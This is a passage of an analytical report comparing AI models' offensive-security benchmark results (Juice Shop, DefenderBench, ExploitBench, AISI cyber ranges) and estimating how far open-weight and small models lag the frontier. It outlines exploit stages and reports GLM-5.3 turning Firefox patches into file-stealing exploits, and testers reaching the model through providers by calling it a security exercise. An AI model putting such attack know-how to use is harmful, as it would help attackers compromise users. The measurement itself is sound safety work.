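Small models also do well on short attacks against a website. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) tested five of them on Juice Shop, an online shop that security trainers built with deliberate flaws. Each model attempted each of eight challenges 100 times, and a successful attempt typically took two or three steps.

| Model | Parameters | Successes in 800 attempts | Success rate |
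|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 788 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 780 | 97.5% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 billion | 765 | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 692 | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 683 | 85.4% |

McGrath had expected 60 to 70 percent. Qwen3.5 27B failed 20 times, while Qwen3 32B, which is slightly bigger but from an earlier generation, failed 117 times.

These scores exaggerate what the models could do against an unfamiliar website. Juice Shop is a famous training target, and when McGrath asked the models about it beforehand, all of them identified it. He also checked only whether an attempt produced the right result. On one challenge, the models passed 98.5 percent of the time without using the technique it was meant to test, because they found an easier route. That route would serve an attacker just as well, but it makes the score a poor measure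 of the harder skill.

### When the first plan fails

An earlier baseline shows how wide the gap can be between what models know about hacking and what they can do. In *DefenderBench*, Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) gave models a multiple-choice quiz about cyber threats and two simulated networks to take over. One network was a regular chain of 12 computers, and the other had a less predictable layout. They ran every test five times and allowed up to 100 steps on each network. The network scores are the share of computers the model controlled at the end.

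| Model | Parameters | Quiz | Chain network | Irregular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | | 25.0 | 19.4% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 58.4 | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4 billion | 71.0 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 60.6 | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 69.6 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | Not published | 74.2 | 100% | 100% |

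A good score on a cybersecurity quiz is very weak evidence that a small model can carry out an attack. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini came within about 3 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the quiz, but it scored only 8.3 percent on the chain network. That is one computer in 12, and it generally captured none beyond its starting point. Choosing actions at random did better. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step before acting raised its average on the two networks by only 2 points.

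These are old models, and DefenderBench tested none between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so its results don't show how well the best models that fit on a gaming card perform. McGrath's discarded challenges give some idea. In three of them, the model had to extract information from a database through a series of requests, each depending on the result of the one before. Qwen3.5 27B, which almost never failed the short challenges, succeeded in 0 of 100, 0 of 100 and 0 of 56 attempts.

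McGrath's set-up probably contributed to those zeros. Attempts ended after 5 to 10 turns, the model could work with only about 8,000 tokens of text, and nothing helped it to keep notes. But models also recovered poorly from failed attempts in the short challenges. In one, the website rejects the obvious first attempt with an error message. Qwen3 32B passed only 62 percent of the time, because it often resent the same rejected input until it ran out of turns. Qwen3-Coder could correctly describe another type of attack but carried it out in only 57 percent of attempts.

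*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from failure more directly. The researchers were interested in malware that carries its own small model and makes decisions without contacting its operator. They tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model could make those decisions by having it attack an isolated practice machine with many deliberate weaknesses, but they didn't build the malware itself. A task counted as complete only if the model proved it had gained control through a particular service on that machine.

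Over three runs, the model attempted 55 tasks and completed 6, or 10.9 percent. It succeeded on the same two services every time, and in both cases an initial scan had pointed to one obvious action. It completed none of the tasks that required inferring the next step. It invented commands, used tools that didn't fit the service and sometimes treated a failure as progress. When told that an approach had failed, it often tried the same thing in different words.

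Even the six successes may not reflect the model's own ability. The surrounding program had ranked the services by how promising they looked, and You and colleagues point out that a fixed script working down that list might have done as well, but they didn't test one. The practice machine has also been a standard teaching target since 2010, so the model may have learned the answers from online tutorials.

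You and colleagues argue that a success rate of one in ten is still worrying when an attempt costs almost nothing. That is true of an attacker who tries thousands of machines and needs only a few to be badly protected, but less true of one with a particular target. Because the model failed on the same services in every run, more attempts on the same machine would probably not have helped. Conventional malware can already attack obvious weaknesses automatically, so the extra danger from a model depends mainly on adaptive planning, which this model lacked.

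### What the surrounding program contributes

The program that turns a model into an agent passes commands and results back and forth, and may also supply documentation, keep notes or check whether an attempt worked. Some programs do so much that the model hardly affects the result.

The clearest example comes from Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and looked for them with a system built around a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The whole system found all nine in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. When they removed the parts people had prepared by hand and credited only what the model found, the model picked out two of the nine faulty lines and described one correctly, but couldn't trigger any of the flaws.

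Conventional software analysis had found nearly all the flaws. The full system credited the model with only one, which another component had also found. Riegler and colleagues had refined their system on the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is not evidence of how well it would do on other software. Their result is a reason to be wary of headlines saying that a tiny model found every flaw in a program. However, they tested only one size of model, so the result doesn't show how much a 30-billion-parameter model would add.

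A better program can still help a model that already has some ability. Nordio and Lotto tried one that keeps the overall plan separate from the details of individual attempts, and used it whenever an ordinary attempt failed. This raised E4B's success rate from 23 to 39 percent. Five ordinary attempts did slightly better, at 41 percent, but used over 50 percent more tokens. The smaller E2B reached 19 percent with the new program and 22 percent with three ordinary attempts, which used fewer tokens.

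With E4B, the new program solved some challenges that a single ordinary attempt had missed. The published percentages fit a total of 243 paired attempts. Only the new program succeeded in 45 of these pairs, and only the ordinary one in 7. Both failed in 142, or 58 percent, so most of the ordinary program's failures remained.

The larger of the small models may benefit more from the program around them. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 on a Mac laptop to look for flaws in source code. It reports in *Beyond Fable* that the model's findings were almost comparable to those of frontier models in the cloud, but only with the right surrounding program. Strong models depend on their programs too. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on the program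 around it.

The failures in these studies differ in how easily a better program can fix them.

| Failure | Recorded by | What a better program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed commands and invented options | Li and colleagues; You and colleagues | Prevent most of them by supplying documentation |
| Choosing the wrong tool | Li and colleagues; You and colleagues | Prevent most of these errors by offering a short list |
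| Losing track of earlier work | You and colleagues | Keep summaries, which helped E4B but hardly helped E2B |
| Mistaking failure for success | You and colleagues | Check the result independently |
| Repeating a failed action | You and colleagues; McGrath | Detect it and stop, but not supply a better idea |
| Describing an attack but not carrying it out | McGrath | Possibly help through clearer tools, which he did not test |

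Repetition is the most serious of these for an attacker who wants to leave a model unsupervised. The program by You and colleagues reliably detected when the model was repeating itself and told it to change its approach, but the model often failed to produce a different one. The same behaviour could help defenders, since a long series of nearly identical failed commands is easy to spot.

A program that supplies documentation helps only if the model can read it. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the web pages behind the questions in their quiz, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose by 27 points, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell substantially, probably because the model couldn't handle so much text.

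### How far behind the frontier?

None of these studies measured how far small models lag behind the frontier, because none ran successive frontier and small models on the same hacking test. The evidence supports only rough estimates, which differ between scripted and adaptive work.

The lag of larger open-weight models sets a minimum for the lag of small ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that leading open-weight models consistently trail closed ones in its tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap in cyber ability was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk to about four. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months. On these figures, small models lag in hacking by an average of at least four months and probably more than six.

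For scripted work, the lag may not be much longer than that. Gemma 4 31B came out almost eight months after GPT-5 and beat it, at low reasoning effort, on Artificial Analysis' hard command-line tasks, which aren't attacks but draw on many of the same skills. A Lawfare article describes an intrusion in which an attacker with little apparent skill relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and claims that a locally hosted Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same level of automation. If so, the lag would be less than eight months, since GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and Qwen 3.6 came out before August 2026. But the article reports no test of this claim, and McGrath's results give reason to doubt it for any intrusion that required many dependent steps.

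DefenderBench gives a minimum lag for very small models on adaptive work. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, captured 90 percent of the benchmark's chain network, while Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, did worse than random choice. Unless some untested model did better, models of up to 8 billion parameters were at least ten months behind by then, and the lag was still growing. No comparable figure exists for models of around 30 billion parameters.

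Cybench is the most promising benchmark for measuring the lag, since both frontier and small models have taken it. The larger open-weight models of CWM's time scored no higher than CWM, so at that level being small added little or nothing to the lag. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reported that the frontier model GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of the challenges, more than any other model in its comparison, which included the small GLM 4.7 Flash. CWM solved 25 percent, but it is an older model and was tested in a different set-up, so the 69-point difference can't be converted into months.

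Refusals distort raw scores here, as they do in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 percent on the same test, well below CWM, because it refused 90.6 percent of attempts. The two figures add up to 100 percent, so it apparently solved everything it didn't refuse.

AISI's own tests would be better evidence. Its 70 short cyber tasks, at four levels of difficulty from nontechnical to expert, would show where small models stop keeping up. AISI also has models attack whole simulated networks, which tests adaptive planning much more thoroughly. No small-model results on either test appear to be public, so the small-model lag on the British government's main tests of frontier hacking ability is unknown.

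## Exploit writing by large open-weight models

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Small models can carry out short, familiar attacks on practice targets, but writing an exploit for well-defended software is much harder, and no one appears to have published small models' scores on this task. Testers have measured exploit writing in the largest open-weight models, one of which wrote working exploits for current versions of Firefox in autumn 2026.

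### From a flaw to an exploit

To use a flaw, an attacker first has to make the program run the faulty code, then supply input that makes it misbehave. Often the program just crashes, which gives the attacker no control. The attacker next has to turn the misbehaviour into something controllable, such as the ability to read or change small parts of the program's memory. Browsers confine this sort of damage to a walled-off area called a sandbox, so the attacker also has to escape the sandbox before they can make the program run their own code.

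Each stage depends on the one before and requires different skills, so a model can do well at the early stages and fail at the later ones. Security researchers count a crash as a proof of concept. Anthropic explains that this shows a flaw is reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it.

A test that counts a crash as success can miss large differences in how well models write exploits. CyberGym, for example, tests whether models can find flaws and confirm them by triggering errors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai measured CyberGym scores of 84.5 percent for its open-weight GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which also gives credit for the later stages of an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

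In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) built that test from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the code in web pages. Each flaw dates from 2024 or later and has a fix. The model gets the source code, the fix, a short description of the flaw and a vulnerable copy of V8 to experiment on, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can discover flaws. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action, to get as far as it can towards a complete exploit. V8's usual defences stay on. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete exploit for any one of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

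Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 achievements, or capability flags:

| Stage | Flags | What the model has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Its input runs the faulty function and the faulty lines |
| Triggering it | 3 | The vulnerable version fails where the repaired one doesn't |
| Limited control | 4 | It can read and change memory inside V8's sandbox |
| Wider control | 5 | It can locate, read and change memory outside the sandbox |
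| Full control | 2 | It can redirect the program and run its own code |

An ordinary program, not an AI model, awards the flags. To check whether a model can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number and requires the model's code to return it. It repeats this several times, rearranging the memory each time, so a lucky guess or a memorised location won't work. The model keeps a flag even if a later attempt fails, so it can work on one stage at a time.

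In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported results for eight public models and for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The public models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 gained full control, and it did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

The public models also did much worse on some kinds of flaw than others. Several gained limited control through flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. None did so through flaws in V8's compiler, where the model has to work out how a series of optimisations will interact and when each will happen. The kind of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview's results. Every model had the fix and the full source code, so the public models' difficulty with compiler flaws seems to come more from weak reasoning than from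 missing facts.

### GLM-5.2 in the US government's tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8. CAISI tested the model on ExploitBench and on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. It scored ExploitBench as the percentage of available flags a model earned across all the flaws.

| Model | ExploitBench | Hard capture-the-flag |
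|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The standard errors are about 1 point on ExploitBench and 3 points on the other test. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, because CAISI tested the closed models without their outer filters and GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

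If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, GLM-5.2 would have earned an average of 3.4 flags and Mythos Preview 9.2. The first two stages have five flags in total, so a model that triggered every flaw but got no further would score 31 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 10 points lower, which suggests that most of its attempts ended at a crash or earlier.

CAISI also combines several tests into one cyber scale, and there GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. That puts it only four months behind. The scale gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, related by:

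odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds of completing it. If its ability is 400 points higher, its odds are ten to one, a 91 percent chance. Chess ratings use the same convention. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the record of which models completed which tasks. For the cyber scale, that record also includes results on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

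Both gaps in the table can be expressed in points. Mythos Preview's odds of earning an ExploitBench flag were 4.9 times GLM-5.2's, a gap of about 275 points. On the capture-the-flag challenges, its odds were 2.9 times GLM-5.2's, a gap of about 190 points. These conversions are only approximate because they treat all the tasks in a test as equally hard.

GLM-5.2 could be four months behind and still have such low scores because the frontier had just made a large jump. GLM-5.2 matched February's Opus 4.6 in June, but Mythos Preview had arrived in April and was far better than Opus 4.6. A lag in months depends on when the frontier passed a certain level, and a gap in scores depends on how far it has risen since, so a short lag can go with a very large gap when the frontier is improving quickly. The four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 also doesn't mean that an open-weight model will take four months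 to match Mythos Preview.

A single score for all kinds of hacking also hides differences between tests. GLM-5.2 was furthest behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but furthest behind GPT-5.5 on the capture-the-flag challenges. The scale's formula cannot represent this because it assumes that a more capable model is more likely to succeed at every task.

Other testers' results support the four-month estimate. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. AISI puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months, depending on the type of test.

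### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI's report two weeks earlier put GLM-5.2's score at 21.4 percent, so differences of two or three points between evaluations don't mean much.

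Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models succeeded on an average of 20. Kimi K3's score of 32 percent is about what a model would get by triggering every flaw and going no further, though Kimi K3 probably earned more flags on some flaws than on others. Its place on the combined cyber scale is less certain than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

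Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability when its weights were released. Mythos Preview was more than 95 days old by then, and it had completed exploits for 18 flaws where Kimi K3 completed none. So open-weight models lagged further behind in completing exploits than in general ability, at least that summer.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, which it released in August, scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double the 24.4 percent it reports for GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that Z.ai counted a flag if the model earned it in any of three versions of a task. This can only raise the score, so the figure shouldn't be compared directly with CAISI's 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that independent testing by Japan's AI Safety Institute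 also found more than twice the exploit-writing ability of the previous model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic published their analysis and sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But they quote a September assessment in which CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If Fasano and colleagues are right, a downloadable model had this ability in August, about four months after a restricted model did in April.

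According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that the company describes GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". If Z.ai is right about the training, GLM-5.2 already had enough parameters to write exploits twice as well. Today's small models may also be worse at writing exploits than their size allows, but this doesn't show that they could improve as much, because GLM-5.2 has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model that fits comfortably on a gaming card.

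### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI has a version of its capabilities index that uses only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores on October 23:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 165 |
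| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scores between GPT-5.4, which was seven months old at the time, and GPT-5.5, which was six months old. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its headline figure on this result. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the 2-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may not be meaningful.

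The six-to-seven-month figure is the age of the matching closed models in October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for about two months. The closed frontier passed 160 in April and GLM-5.3 reached that score in August, so the open-weight lag was about four months. No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's score of 165 by October, so that lag was already six months and still growing.

Timing also complicates the comparison with general ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag for general ability is an average over many days, while the cyber lag is for a single date, before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. With that model included, Raschka put the general lag at 93 days on December 3. Moonshot AI's early results suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better than GLM-5.3 at hacking, which would shorten the cyber lag as well. Open-weight models probably gain hacking ability somewhat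 later than general ability, but these figures don't establish that it takes twice as long.

### Attacks on Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it sends them to users. Someone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security researchers call the delay before users get the fix the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

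In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security patches into exploits on its own. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model got a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of that version's release. Mozilla describes security fixes as routine improvements, so the model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws. After a first instruction to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, it worked without help.

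*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to the attacker. Such a page could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

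GLM-5.3 had to do more than understand a fix. In one attempt, it gained control over some of the browser's memory, but Firefox's defences still kept it from the file, so it had to diagnose crashes, drop approaches that failed and add further stages. For the most recent versions, it combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with an undisclosed one. These tasks go beyond ExploitBench, which specifies the flaw from the start. They also require the kind of adaptive planning at which small models have done worst.

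The six successes are not independent, however. They cover three main releases and one minor update to each, and attacks on the newest versions relied on the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed, though they think the attack might work with better instructions or a stronger model.

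The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Research on the Firefox attacks cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. A criminal could skip some of this work but would probably also have to pay for some failed attempts.

A malicious page is also only part of a real attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026) points out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. With Firefox, victims would have to visit the page before they installed the update. Mozilla now releases updates every week, so an attacker who needs one or two days to write an exploit has only a few days to use it. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that patch gaps also exist in phone operating systems and router firmware, and that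 many phones and routers get updates much more slowly.

The Firefox test doesn't give a precise lag because no closed model has taken it. The nearest comparison is Anthropic's June study, in which Mythos Preview produced 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's task was easier in that it could choose among all the available fixes and needed only one successful attack per version, but harder in that it had to find the useful fixes itself.

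### The hardware these models need

None of these models fits on a gaming card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, which takes about 753 gigabytes, on NVIDIA's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. Published figures for the size of GLM-5.3 range from 320 billion parameters to about 750 billion, the size of its predecessor. Even at 320 billion parameters, the model would take 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which would fill five RTX 5090 cards and leave no room for the record of a two-day task.

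The lags in exploit writing are therefore those of large open-weight models, and small models lag by at least as much. In October, small models were at least six months behind the frontier at a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a news digest written by AI agents, suggests that some attacks may not need the full-sized GLM-5.3. It says that in Anthropic's tests a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The digest doesn't specify the model's size or how much help it had, so this can't be counted as a small-model result or compared with Epoch AI's failure with Chrome.

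Attackers can use a large model without owning a server. Ament and colleagues paid to use GLM-5.3 through online services and presented the work as a security exercise. No provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

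## Long network attacks carried out without human help

A working exploit usually gets an attacker into one computer. To reach a company's valuable files, the attacker then has to explore the network, collect login details and move from machine to machine, and most steps depend on something learned earlier. Short tests can't show whether a model can sustain this, so testers use cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack. On one British range, the best open-weight model of June 2026 was almost seven months behind the frontier, compared with four months on short tasks.

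### Why length may be a barrier of its own

Suppose that an attack has n steps, that a model completes each step with probability p, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Then:

P(whole attack) = pⁿ

A model that completes 95 percent of steps finishes 19 percent of 32-step attacks, while one that completes 98 percent of steps finishes 52 percent. A slightly less reliable model could therefore lag much further on long attacks than on short tasks without lacking any particular skill. A tester with only a few dozen short tasks could easily miss the difference between 95 and 98 percent.

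After a failure, real agents can read the error message and try again. With one try per step, a model that succeeds on 80 percent of tries would complete fewer than 0.1 percent of 32-step attacks. With three independent tries per step, it would complete 99.2 percent of steps and 77 percent of attacks. If retries worked like this, an attack's length would hardly be a barrier.

But retries are seldom independent. Nordio and Lotto's small models gained much less from extra attempts than they would have if each try were independent, probably because some challenges were beyond them. Suppose each step has a 5 percent chance of being impossible for a model, however often it tries. The chance that a 32-step attack contains no such step is 0.95³², or 19 percent again, but this time retrying doesn't help because the same step would stop every run on that network. The attacker might still succeed on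 a different network.

Small mistakes adding up over many steps also don't explain well how small models have failed so far. At the success rate Qwen3.5 27B achieved in McGrath's short website attacks, it would complete 32 equally easy steps about 70 percent of the time. But it failed every attempt at the longer challenges he discarded, partly because he set tight limits and probably also because the steps were harder.

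Long attacks need memory as well. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens take up 15 gibibytes of a gaming card's memory. In the British tests, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and that maximum is 5,000 times as many. Large models can't hold a whole run in memory either, but a small model on a home computer would have to summarise its work far more often, and each summary could leave out a detail the model needs later.

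### Short and long tasks on the same models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most useful comparison because it gave the same models both kinds of test. AISI chose two open-weight models that might have been the best at hacking when they came out, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

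Each short task tests a specific skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 are for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

The long test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and starts with the model already inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

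| | 70 short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 per task | 10 runs for most models |
| Token limit | 2.5 million per attempt | 100 million per run |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

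DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on the range, and probably by more, because Sonnet 4.5 was behind the frontier in hacking. Both models lagged further on the long attack than on the short tasks, and AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months at all four levels of difficulty. If difficulty alone made the lag longer, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind on the expert tasks. The extra lag on the range is therefore more plausibly due to the length of the task, although eight expert tasks are too few to be sure.

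AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't plan and keep working for so long.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. This suggests that it met an obstacle it couldn't get past, perhaps a skill it lacked or a record of its work that had grown too long. A model that was a little less reliable at everything would more likely have fallen behind from the start.

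The difference between four and seven months is also less precise than it looks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, so a modest drop in GLM-5.2's relative performance could add almost three months to its lag.

Irregular found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2 with different tests. The model solved some self-contained tasks that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach after a failure. But it solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks. It often finished exploring the network or completed an early stage, then failed to complete the rest of the attack. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on these scenarios. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as those of the other three models, and that it lagged mainly in sustaining work over long chains of dependent steps.

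Open-weight models have nevertheless been catching up. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In its 2026 comparison, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true lags may be slightly shorter than it reported.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 is already good enough to change what attackers do. He calls it the first open-weight model that people widely consider capable of the long, independent work that Opus 4.5 made possible in November 2025. Attackers who used closed models for such work risked exposure because the companies running them could watch what they did. With GLM-5.2, attackers can run everything privately on eight data-centre chips.

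AISI's range result fits this comparison with Opus 4.5 well. Saxe also says many users rate GLM-5.2 as equal or nearly equal to GPT-5.5, which is harder to reconcile with CAISI's tests, where GPT-5.5 scored far higher. But his main argument doesn't depend on that rating, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for a particular target, and many company networks are badly protected.

Newer open-weight models may have got past the point where GLM-5.2 stalled. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot AI released its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on long-running tasks, splitting the records of its attempts into compacted segments. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, the fastest of which took 12 hours, suggest that it can work unaided for many hours, but they aren't evidence that it can move through a network.

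AISI's published comparison included no small models. At the level GLM-5.2 reached on "The Last Ones", small models probably lag the frontier by at least the same seven months or so, and could lag by much more.

### Measuring length in hours

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing attacks, since one step can take a minute and another a day. Many researchers instead measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR assigned a human time to each of 228 tasks and fitted a curve relating that time to the chance of success. A standard form of the curve is:

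odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, H is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The same paper notes that the whole curve is a more complete summary than the 50 percent horizon alone. For an attacker who gets only one chance, the 80 percent horizon may be more relevant.

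Horizons can also be converted into lags. Suppose that the frontier horizon doubles every D months. It then grows by a factor of 2^(m ÷ D) in m months. To find how long ago the frontier was at another model's level, set that factor equal to the ratio of the two horizons and solve for m:

lag = D × log₂(frontier horizon ÷ other horizon)

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated these quantities for hacking using seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten professionals. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The frontier horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The best two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. The open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier.

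That lag equals one doubling time, so the formula implies that GLM-5's horizon was about half the frontier's, or about 1.6 hours if the frontier's was 3.2. This result, too, is for a large model.

For a small model, suppose that the horizon is 24 minutes. This number is invented, but it shows how the formula works. The frontier's 3.2 hours is 192 minutes, which is eight times as long:

lag = 5.7 × log₂(192 ÷ 24) = 5.7 × 3 = 17.1 months

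The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of 9.8 months, which Lyptus found for the whole period since 2019, the same two horizons give a lag of more than 29 months.

The formula also assumes that the frontier has followed a smooth trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on its cyber index. If the horizon of a model that far ahead of trend were used as the frontier, the formula would overstate another model's lag in calendar time by about seven months.

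Horizons from different studies can't go into the same calculation either. In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of six minutes. Lyptus' 3.2 hours is 32 times as long, or five doublings. At Lyptus' own doubling rate, that increase should have taken more than two years, but the newest models in the two studies came out less than a year apart. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks and the test conditions.

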